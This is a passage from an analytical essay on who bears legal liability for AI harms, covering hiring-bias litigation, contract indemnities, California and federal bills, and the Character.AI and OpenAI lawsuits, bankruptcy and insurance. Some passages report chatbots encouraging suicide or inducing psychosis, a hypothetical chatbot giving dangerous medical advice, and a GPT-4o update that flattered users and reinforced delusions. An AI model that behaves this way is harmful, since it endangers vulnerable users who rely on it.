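On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that she will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate or that Workday was in fact its customers' agent.

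According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says it only supplies the software and made none of the disputed hiring decisions. It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. If the court finds that comparison sound, the plaintiffs will have serious difficulty showing, as they must, that the tools caused the rejections.

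The fight over group claims matters for safety as well as procedure. One applicant's rejections are weak evidence of bias and may not be worth a lawyer's time, so many people would not sue if they had to do it alone. Workday says the data exchanged in the case contain no ages, which is why the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. A supplier with millions of records still cannot measure a disparity if nobody has collected the necessary information.

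### How far would the agency rule reach?

Workday's customers could still be liable even if Workday were too, because Judge Lin's order starts from the rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else. Employers would therefore still have a reason to check how their recruiters use the scores, and Workday would gain a reason to test the tool.

The rule could still encourage suppliers to change how they describe their products. A tool that automatically rejects applicants looks more like an agent than one that ranks them and leaves the decision to a recruiter. Chang would treat the supplier as an agent in both cases if recruiters almost never overrule the ranking. That is sensible, but proving how often recruiters overrule it requires records that belong to the employers.

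The theory also does not cover many model developers. Chang argues that an employer that downloads a model with public weights and runs it itself has delegated nothing to the publisher and bears the liability alone. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have included a similar agency rule, which counts as an agent anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated decision system.

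### How contracts move the loss afterwards

A court's division of liability often doesn't determine who finally pays, because the companies may have agreed by contract to divide it differently. Chang regards these agreements as the normal way to allocate the risk, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 business customers. The agreements shift liability mainly through three kinds of clause.

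With a *disclaimer*, the supplier sells its software "as is" and promises little or nothing about how well it works. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that American courts stopped enforcing such disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but they have largely survived for software. A *liability cap* limits what the supplier owes its customer, for example to the fees the customer paid over the past year. With an *indemnity*, the supplier agrees to cover certain claims against the customer, or the customer agrees to cover claims against the supplier that arise from how the customer uses the system.

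Indemnities come with conditions. A supplier might refuse to pay if the customer reported the claim late, modified the system, switched off a filter or used the system for an excluded purpose. Some conditions improve safety, since a customer that would lose its cover by switching off a filter has a good reason to leave it on. Others mainly protect the supplier. For example, an indemnity that excludes claims arising from combining the model with other software may be worth very little to an integrator, because combining them is its business.

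A hypothetical claim shows how these clauses interact. A small dental practice uses a chatbot, which an integrator built on a developer's model, to answer patients at night. The chatbot tells a patient with a spreading infection to wait until Monday, and the patient ends up in intensive care. A court values the harm at $600,000 and holds all three firms jointly and severally liable, assigning 20% of the fault to the practice, 30% to the integrator and 50% to the developer.

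| Contract terms and assets | Practice pays ($000) | Integrator pays ($000) | Developer pays ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terms about liability | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Integrator caps what it owes the practice at $30,000 | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Each customer indemnifies its supplier | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Same indemnities, but the practice has only $250,000 | 250 | 350 | 0 |
| Same, and the integrator has only $100,000 | 250 | 100 | 250 |

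In the second row, the patient collects the whole judgment from the practice. The practice recovers the developer's $300,000 share but only $30,000 from the integrator. The cap does not bind the patient, who never agreed to it, so the integrator would have paid its full share if the patient had collected from it directly.

In the third row, the developer pays its share and recovers it from the integrator, which passes both companies' shares on to the practice, so the practice pays for everything despite having only 20% of the fault. The last two rows show that indemnities protect the developer only to the extent that its customers can pay. A developer that relies on them therefore has a reason to check that its customers are insured, but that check doesn't establish that they are careful.

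### Why small deployers can be left with risks they cannot reduce

Suppose 1,000 dental practices use the same chatbot and together can expect one such accident a year. The developer could prevent it by spending $200,000 a year on the model. This would save the developer money if it bore $300,000 of the loss, but not if indemnities returned the whole loss to the practices. Each practice would then expect to lose $600 a year and would gain if all of them contributed $200, but no single practice can buy the improvement or organise the other 999.

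A practice can still prevent this accident by allowing the chatbot only to book appointments, which might cost less than improving the model. Liability for the deployer is useful here because only the deployer decides whether a booking assistant should also give medical advice. It is less useful once the practice has taken sensible precautions and the remaining risk comes from the model. Kretschmer and colleagues write that the last company in contact with the user may have "no knowledge, technological capacity or power to offer a remedy".

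The practice's only remaining choice is whether to keep the chatbot. If the practice has few assets, the judgment-proof problem applies here too, and it may keep a chatbot whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

Ball would like suppliers to share more of this risk by contract. He notes that cloud companies routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses, and imagines AI systems that negotiate terms suited to each customer, with more generous cover for a florist than for a hospital. Terms that reflected each customer's safeguards could reward careful deployers. However, deployers with the most dangerous uses would get the least protection from faults they cannot fix. Under today's standard contracts, a small business also has little power to negotiate better terms.

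Kretschmer and colleagues would instead restrict such contracts. For systems that developers keep updating, they propose a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly. Developers could not use contracts to pass this duty to deployers or users. This would keep some of the loss with the company that can change the model, although larger customers might prefer a lower price to the protection.

### California's AB 316

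Some lawmakers have started with the narrower problem that every company in the chain might blame the AI. Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, and the governor signed it in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

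If a firm could escape liability by blaming its AI system, the victim would bear the loss, because the system has no money and nobody can sue it. California has now ruled out this defence, which is close to the argument Air Canada made about its chatbot. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, presents the law as a way of promoting responsible use that will hold up as the technology changes.

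But AB 316 does not divide liability between developers and deployers. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. They can also present evidence that someone else was at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The dental practice could not blame the chatbot, but the practice and the developer could blame each other. The injured patient still has to prove as much as before.

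### The AI LEAD Act puts the developer first

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would divide liability between developers and deployers. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Deployers would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

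If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that did neither. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer.

Under these rules, the dental practice would usually avoid paying for faults in the model. It would also have a reason to choose a developer that could pay a judgment, since it would take on the developer's liability if it bought from a nearly bankrupt start-up or an unreachable foreign company. This addresses the judgment-proof problem while the practice is still choosing a model. Deployers might respond by buying only from the largest developers, which would make it harder for small ones to compete even if their models were safer.

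The bill's main weakness is that it can let careless deployers escape liability. A practice that ignored complaints about its chatbot has neither modified nor intentionally misused it, so under the bill the developer could be liable but the practice would not be. Yet only the practice can monitor those complaints. In the hallucination model described earlier, making the developer fully liable similarly made the doctor less willing to check. A negligence claim under state law might fill the gap, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

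Its rule for cases where both companies are at fault is also unclear. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That phrase combines joint and several liability with several liability. A court would have to decide which rule Congress meant, which would determine who bears an insolvent defendant's share.

The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. This could invalidate some of the clauses in the dental example, though what counts as "unreasonably" is open to dispute. For contracts between businesses, the ban covers those a developer makes with deployers, but not every contract in the chain. An integrator that substantially modifies a model may itself count as a developer.

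Supporters argue that the bill would reward safe design, which Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* contrasts with rushing systems to market. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, as long as the lawsuit was filed afterward. The safe-design argument does not justify this provision, because compensating victims of past accidents cannot make past designs safer. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025.

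### Do these laws just target the richest defendant?

Critics say that laws of this kind hold developers liable because developers have money. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument about the FAIRR Act in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. That earlier Senate bill would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities laws, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

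Solowey argues that the user can usually prevent violations at lower cost than the developer. A brokerage firm has a compliance department and knows what it is using the model for. Even an individual can get legal advice about one trade, while the developer would have to guard against every possible violation by every user. If both were liable, regulators and private plaintiffs would pursue the developer because it is better known and can pay more. Developers would then regularly pay for their users' violations.

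This is convincing for a brokerage that deliberately misuses a general-purpose model, but less so when many users run into the same problem. The cost of a developer's fix should then be compared with the total cost of the precautions it would replace. Suppose 50,000 people would each need $1,000 of legal advice to avoid a common violation, and the developer could prevent most of the violations with a $5 million filter. The filter costs far more than one person's advice, but everyone's advice together costs $50 million.

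The judgment-proof problem can also make a developer's wealth a legitimate reason to hold it liable, but only if the developer can reduce the risk. If it cannot distinguish a fraudulent use from millions of ordinary ones, liability will mostly lead it to raise prices or restrict useful features.

Under Ball's more general proposal, AI companies that joined a contract-based system would be protected from tort claims. In return, their contracts would guarantee customers compensation for specified failures. In another version, a developer that followed industry best practices would get a safe harbour from liability. This could encourage precautions developers might otherwise skip, provided someone kept the standards up to date. But a developer that had met the standards would have little financial reason to do more.

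Misuse that injures someone outside the contract is a harder problem. One of Ball's readers objected that the main question in the liability debate is what a careless developer owes a third party. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but two companies have no reason to make it generous unless the law sets a minimum. He also says that his system probably would not cover catastrophic risks on its own.

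### Federal moves to override state law

Congress's decision on whether states can keep their own rules could matter as much as how any one bill divides liability. A single national standard would let a developer design one set of precautions instead of following different laws in different states. But if Congress removed state liability without replacing it, developers would save money whether or not they were careful.

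The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that it would override certain state AI rules but let states pass stronger protections. The law firm doubts that this would produce the single rulebook the draft is meant to create, since general state laws, such as consumer-protection statutes, might still apply. The AI LEAD Act would also let states go further, so neither proposal would give developers the uniform limit on liability that opponents of differing state laws want.

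The federal government can weaken enforcement without changing who is liable. In January 2025 the federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang notes that neither step changed the statutes Mobley relies on, and his lawsuit has continued. But with less public enforcement, whether employers and their suppliers face any cost for a biased tool depends more on private plaintiffs and on whether judges let them sue as a group.

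## What have the first AI lawsuits changed?

Character.AI and OpenAI both added protections for young users after families sued them. Regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing the two companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the lawsuits caused. Claimants sued Google and Microsoft alongside these developers, but no public evidence shows that either has changed how it finances, hosts or approves other companies' AI.

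### Character.AI from the first lawsuit to the sale

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over her son's death, about two months after Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI. That week, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. It also promised to show minors less suggestive material and to tell users when they had spent an hour on the platform.

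The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning on Safety* reports that, before both the deal and the lawsuit, the startup's employees had worried about how its chatbots affected children. By the end of 2024, parents had filed a second suit, and the Texas attorney general had announced an investigation.

In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. Three more families sued in September, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. In late October, Character.AI said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. It cut their daily limit from two hours to zero by 25 November and introduced age checks, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

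The five family cases ended together. According to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026), the parties to the Texas case asked the court on 6 January 2026 to pause it because they had reached a settlement, which they expected to resolve the similar cases too. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that it encourages suicide and exposes minors to sexual exploitation.

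On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

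### What else was pushing the developers?

| Change | Lawsuits beforehand | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces a crisis pop-up and time notices (October 2024) | *Garcia*, the same week | Press coverage of the death |
| OpenAI launches parental controls (September 2025) | *Raine*, a month earlier | Press coverage, a letter from 44 attorneys general, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing |
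| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors (October to November 2025) | Five family suits | The same federal inquiry and hearing, a new California law, a proposed federal ban |

The pop-up came closest in time to a lawsuit. But a company can rarely design and test such a feature within days, so Character.AI had probably started work on it before Garcia filed her complaint. The company may have been preparing for the suit or the news coverage, or it may have had another reason.

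Character.AI's restriction on open-ended chat came a full year after the first suit, so *Garcia* alone is unlikely to have caused it. Pressure rose sharply in September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into chatbots and children, a Senate subcommittee heard from bereaved parents, and the three new families sued, all within about a week. In October, California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors in the same week that Character.AI announced its restriction. These events were too close together to tell from the dates which one mattered most.

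The lawsuits, hearings and news coverage also influenced one another. Parents who had lost children testified in the Senate after their lawsuits had made their stories public. A lawsuit can therefore lead to a safety change through Congress or the press even if the company isn't very worried about damages. If so, adding up their effects as if they were separate would be misleading, because the hearings might have been less forceful without the lawsuits.

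Character.AI probably had commercial reasons not to exclude young people from its main product. They made up so much of its audience that its interim chief executive partly blamed a slowdown in user growth on the start of the school year, according to The Information. Excluding them was expensive for a company that was already losing money.

Later changes are harder to classify as safety measures. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes new content filters and age checks that arrived alongside more advertising and a replacement model that one user found generic. It attributes the changes to a mix of regulation and the poor economics of AI apps. The replacement model might have been introduced to improve safety, to save money, or both.

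Nobody has published evidence on whether the restriction made teenagers safer. Kentucky alleges in its complaint that the restriction was not a complete ban. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the families' lawyers worried about how the company would enforce it and how suddenly losing access would affect teenagers who had become dependent on a chatbot. Teenagers could also move to another service. In a July 2025 study by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

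### OpenAI's changes and the lawsuits that followed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August 2025. OpenAI said the same day that it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them about a month later. The controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

The timing is better evidence of a lawsuit's influence for OpenAI's controls than for Character.AI's restriction, because OpenAI announced its plan before the federal inquiry and the Senate hearing. But 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the suit, and OpenAI may already have been working on the controls.

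Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) also count five private suits filed on 13 and 14 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say ChatGPT convinced him over three months that life was suffering and death was freedom. Two others involve people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis.

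These filings are weak evidence that OpenAI's changes failed. Lawsuits often follow an injury by a year or more, and Tech Justice Law says its group of cases concerns the design and release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Publicity about earlier cases also helps injured people find lawyers. A fair test would compare how often similar users were seriously harmed before and after each change, but no such figures are public.

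The state suits also have their own causes. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a large settlement with Meta in August 2026 encouraged attorneys general to pursue other technology companies. The eight October complaints share a legal team and long identical passages, so they are closer to one decision to sue than to eight independent judgments about ChatGPT.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They say that some of its safeguards are easy to get around and that it released new models without enough testing. OpenAI could reduce its exposure to such accusations by making ChatGPT safer or by promising less. Promising less would help less against an injury claim based on a defective design, because the claimant does not have to show that the company said anything false.

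### Who paid the families?

Nolan reports that the court filings disclosed no settlement terms and contained no admission of liability. The public therefore does not know how much the five families received, how Google and Character.AI divided any payment, whether insurers contributed, or whether either company promised to change its products.

Suing Google probably increased what the families received. Google was much better able to pay than Character.AI, which was running out of cash, and the families would have had reason to accept less if they could have collected only from Character.AI. Only the settlement agreements could confirm this, because a defendant can join a settlement to end the claims against it while a co-defendant or an insurer provides the money.

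Google's payment was probably small compared with the $2.7 billion it had already spent on the deal. Even $50 million would have been less than 2% of that. A cost of that size might lead Google to put an indemnity into its next contract with a start-up, but would rarely justify turning down a valuable deal. Because the terms are secret, other backers and cloud hosts can't use the settlement to estimate what a similar claim might cost them.

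### Would Character.AI have failed anyway?

In its court papers, Character.AI partly blames the lawsuits for its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that lists "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" alongside high costs. The chief executive also cited legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

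The company's finances suggest that it would have been in serious trouble without a single lawsuit. Bot Mutiny passes on these figures from 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration:

- Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025.
- From January to August 2026, computing cost $56.1 million and staff cost $19.7 million, or about $9.5 million a month together.
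- Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million in a month.

Character.AI would have lost about $4.2 million a month in 2026 even if it had earned its record revenue every month and had no legal fees. It actually lost $8 million to $9 million in August. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

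Lawsuits could still have hastened Character.AI's failure in ways that do not appear as legal bills. They may have discouraged investors, and the restrictions on minors probably reduced its number of users. Koebler argues that larger AI companies have similar costs but can keep raising money or subsidise AI with advertising revenue. If investors refused to rescue Character.AI because of the claims against it, then liability changed what they funded, but no investor has publicly given that reason.

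### Was Character.AI judgment-proof?

Character.AI is probably judgment-proof by now. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the platform bid included $24.7 million in cash, which would bring the cash from the two sales to $44.7 million. The Miami jury in the Tesla case valued the losses from one crash at nearly three times that amount.

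The company was in a different position when Sewell Setzer was using its chatbot. Investors had put in $150 million in 2023, at a valuation of $1 billion. It could have paid a judgment of tens of millions of dollars, so a lack of assets is a poor explanation for its having so few safeguards. It may have thought a lawsuit unlikely, since no American court had yet ruled on a claim like Garcia's.

The later restriction on minors also fits poorly with the theory that judgment-proof companies take too little care. Character.AI gave up an important group of users when it was losing money and had less and less to lose from a large judgment. But some of the pressure on it did not depend on its assets, and a company too poor to fear damages may still have reasons to become safer. A regulator can order it to change its product, it must pay defence lawyers long before any verdict, and a potential buyer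 will offer less for it while claims are unresolved.

State suits are particularly useful against such a company because a bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits, while a state can usually keep seeking an order that protects the public. The state still cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy. Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

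In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of Character.AI users' data. They said that 2.1 million of the American accounts belonged to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Character.AI has since said that the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or their data. The states' objections are a more likely reason for that exclusion than the family lawsuits, which ended months earlier.

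In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to go further and pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company had the right to use the underlying data. A delay would be expensive for creditors, because the company loses money every month it keeps running.

### What could an injured user collect now?

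In a bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid first, up to the value of their collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees and the bills for running the business, come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. People with injury claims normally rank below all of these and share what is left with unpaid suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Only shareholders rank lower.

Little money may be left for them. If Character.AI kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month between its filing and the planned closing of the sales around 31 December, it would lose $21 million to $24 million, about half of the cash from the sales. Google's $2.7 billion will not help, because most of it cannot have stayed in the company. That sum would have covered losses of $9 million a month for 25 years.

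*Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to tell users about the bankruptcy case through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail. Most users have no claim, but someone who was harmed and has not yet sued may not see the notice and could miss a deadline for filing one.

Injured users probably can't get compensation from Character.AI's buyer either. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wants to sell its assets free and clear of claims, as far as the law allows. Selling this way raises the price, which helps existing creditors, but frees the new owner from liability for most past injuries.

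The new owner will be responsible for harm it causes from then on, but it may be judgment-proof as well. Harrison Dupré reports that Smirks and Pangs was incorporated on 13 November 2026, a day before Character.AI proposed it as a bidder, and that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind it. Limited liability would normally protect Octave's other assets. The bankruptcy could therefore recreate the problem that made families want a second defendant.

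A solvent co-defendant helps a victim most when the other company is bankrupt, but only if the law makes the co-defendant pay the bankrupt company's share. Florida, where Garcia sued, does not require this for most negligence and product claims, so she might have collected much less from a verdict against Google than its wealth suggests.

### Can the bankruptcy release Google?

Character.AI's bankruptcy does not automatically stop anyone from suing Google, which is not bankrupt. Before 2024, however, some courts approved bankruptcy plans that barred claims against people and companies that were not bankrupt, in return for money they contributed to the plan. The bar applied even to victims who objected.

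The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family, had offered up to $6 billion in return for protection from opioid lawsuits. The Court held 5–4 that a bankruptcy plan cannot release the Sacklers from victims' claims without the victims' consent. Jones Day's *The Year in Bankruptcy 2025* (2026) describes 2024 as the year that resolved the long controversy over such releases for owners and insiders.

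A Character.AI bankruptcy plan therefore could not take away an injured user's claim against Google unless that user agreed. But the Court did not decide what counts as agreement, and some plans treat creditors as consenting if they fail to object. *US Trustee Calls Out BlockFills' Ch. 11 Plan Releases* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, opposed releases in a cryptocurrency company's plan as recently as May 2026. Silence would be weak evidence of consent from users who learned of the case only from a blog post or not at all.

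The ruling does not help the five families who settled, since they presumably gave up their claims against Google by contract. It affects safety mainly by making it harder for backers to avoid liability. If a wealthy backer could buy protection from every claim through a failed start-up's bankruptcy, it would have less reason to check on the start-up beforehand.

### Did Google or Microsoft change their own conduct?

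Adding Google as a defendant was supposed to improve safety as well as increase the money available for compensation. As a host and backer, Google could have required chatbot companies to check users' ages, test how their models respond to suicidal teenagers, or show that they had fixed known problems. There is no public evidence that it introduced such conditions because of *Garcia* or the settlement.

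Google gave up its convertible note in Character.AI as part of the August 2024 deal, before Garcia sued. Character.AI made the safety changes that followed, and there is no public report that Google asked for them. Google may have made private demands or become more cautious about which start-ups it finances, but either would be hard to see from outside, because contracts with cloud customers are rarely public and there is usually no public record of the deals a company declines.

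If Google changed its own chatbots, it would be hard to tell whether the lawsuits were the cause. The federal inquiry of September 2025 covered its parent company, Alphabet, directly, so stronger protections for teenagers who use Gemini could be a response to the regulator instead. A new rule for unrelated companies that rent Google's processors would be better evidence of the lawsuits' effect, especially if hosts that nobody had sued did not adopt one.

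A host has less power to impose safety conditions on a customer that can switch both its model and its computers. To save money, Character.AI moved its chatbots to cheaper computing capacity and began adapting models with public weights instead of training its own, according to Bot Mutiny. Strict safety conditions would give such a customer another reason to leave.

There is even less evidence of change at Microsoft. Nothing public shows that it has delayed an OpenAI model or asked for longer tests because of the *Adams* suit over its alleged approval of GPT-4o. OpenAI's parental controls were available more than two months before Adams's estate filed its complaint, so they can't be a result of suing Microsoft.

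## How do insurers respond, and do they make AI safer?

Insurers have mostly responded to AI lawsuits by excluding AI from ordinary business policies and selling separate cover with low limits. No public evidence shows that either step has made an AI system safer. In other industries, insurers have helped reduce accidents, mainly where they could check what their customers were doing and charge the careless ones more.

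Under a liability policy, a company pays a premium and the insurer pays the damages the company owes to other people, up to a limit. The insurer usually pays for the company's lawyers too.

### When does cover make a company more careful?

Suppose the developer in the hospital example is the only liable company and has $30 million of assets. It has a 3% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and it can halve that chance by spending $1 million on retraining. In the table, the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

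| Insurance | Developer's expected cost without retraining ($m) | With retraining ($m) | Does it retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.45 | No |
| Full cover, insurer cannot check the retraining | 3.00 | 4.00 | No |
| Full cover, insurer can check the retraining | 3.00 | 2.50 | Yes |

Given the choice, this developer buys no insurance, because going without costs it only $0.9 million a year. Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause have the least reason to buy cover, which is the main argument for making it compulsory. If the law forced the developer to buy full cover and the insurer could check the retraining, the developer would retrain to save $0.5 million. If the insurer could not check, the cover would pay victims without making the model safer, as would happen with a backer that could not check the retraining.

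Insurance can also make a careful company careless, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. A developer with $100 million of assets would retrain if it had no insurance, since it would bear the whole loss. With full cover at a fixed premium, it would save nothing by retraining. Insurers usually limit this problem with a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer pays. But retraining would be worth its cost to the developer only if the deductible were at least $67 million, and few companies would want such a policy.

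Insurers have tools besides price. A clinic's insurer could require, as a condition of cover, that a nurse read the chatbot's overnight conversations every morning, and send an inspector to check whether she does. It could also refuse to cover the clinic, which matters most when landlords, lenders or customers require proof of insurance.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for an AI insurance market, provides the best precedents. When premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began to pool confidential claims files and study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for cover. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitors and drugs also improved over those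 decades, so the insurers' work does not explain the whole fall, but no single hospital had enough accidents to learn what the pooled files showed.

### What insurers cannot see

Insurers have little history to use in pricing AI risk, and that history quickly goes out of date. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, so a questionnaire completed at the start of the year may no longer describe the product accurately by the end. They also cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

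Like a cloud host, an insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones may lose the careful ones first. Competition can make this worse, because an insurer that demands safeguards may lose customers to one that does not. According to Trout and colleagues, if cyber insurers had set minimum standards earlier, controls such as two-step logins might have spread sooner and reduced the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

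A policy may also pay mainly for lawyers, because even a company that wins every trial, as DuPont did, can have large legal bills. Many policies deduct legal costs from the limit, so if a long defence uses $3 million of a $5 million policy, $2 million is left for the victim. Five defendants usually hire five sets of lawyers. These costs give insurers a reason to want fewer lawsuits, which can come from safer products or from customers keeping fewer written records.

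### One model failure and a thousand claims

Insurers rely on accidents happening separately, so that premiums from the majority who have no accident cover the losses of the few who do. But when thousands of businesses use the same AI model, a single fault can injure customers at all of them at once.

Suppose one insurer covers the 1,000 dental practices from the earlier example, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of a $600,000 claim. It expects to pay $600,000 a year, or $600 per practice. If the accidents have separate causes, such as a receptionist who ignores a warning, the chance of more than five in one year is only about 0.06%, so a $3 million reserve is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

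Now suppose that the accidents can only come from a faulty update to the model, which reaches every practice on the same night. The average loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $600 million in the other, so it must keep $600 million available at all times. If its investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $48,000 a year per practice, 80 times the expected loss. If the accidents were separate, the reserve would cost $240 per practice.

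The AI industry is closer to the second case than most insurers would like. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change about a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Every product that used the updated model would have had the same flaw. The danger is reduced because developers offer several models that fail in different ways, many integrators keep a rival's model as a backup, and developers fix faults quickly. But a backup helps more with an outage than with bad advice, because the integrator has to notice the advice is bad before switching.

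Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, also distinguishes one large loss from many linked ones. Asianet Newsable reports that he thinks insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that spreads into a systemic, correlated loss.

Courts can also cause correlated losses. A single appeal ruling that made cloud hosts or model suppliers liable would increase claims under every policy those companies already held, all priced under the old law. Trout and colleagues note that American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine changed in ways insurers had not predicted. Spreading liability to new defendants may therefore make insurance scarce for a few years, even if it improves incentives in the long run.

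### Which AI risks have insurers excluded?

Most American businesses hold a general liability policy, which covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. Until recently these policies rarely mentioned AI, so they may have unintentionally covered harm caused by it. Trout and colleagues say that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from this "silent" cover, which no one had priced.

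In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for the insurance industry, offered insurers general liability exclusions for generative AI. Insurers had asked for them, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for all three kinds of injury when they arise from generative AI, as Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains. A narrower form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third is for separate policies covering products and completed work.

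CG 40 47 would exclude a claim like Megan Garcia's, because it alleges that a chatbot contributed to a death. The exclusion would make little difference to a claim like the one against Air Canada, because general liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses anyway. The same ISO filing introduced an exclusion for punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). A company whose policy has that exclusion would itself have to pay an award like the $200 million against Tesla, so insurance would not weaken the deterrent.

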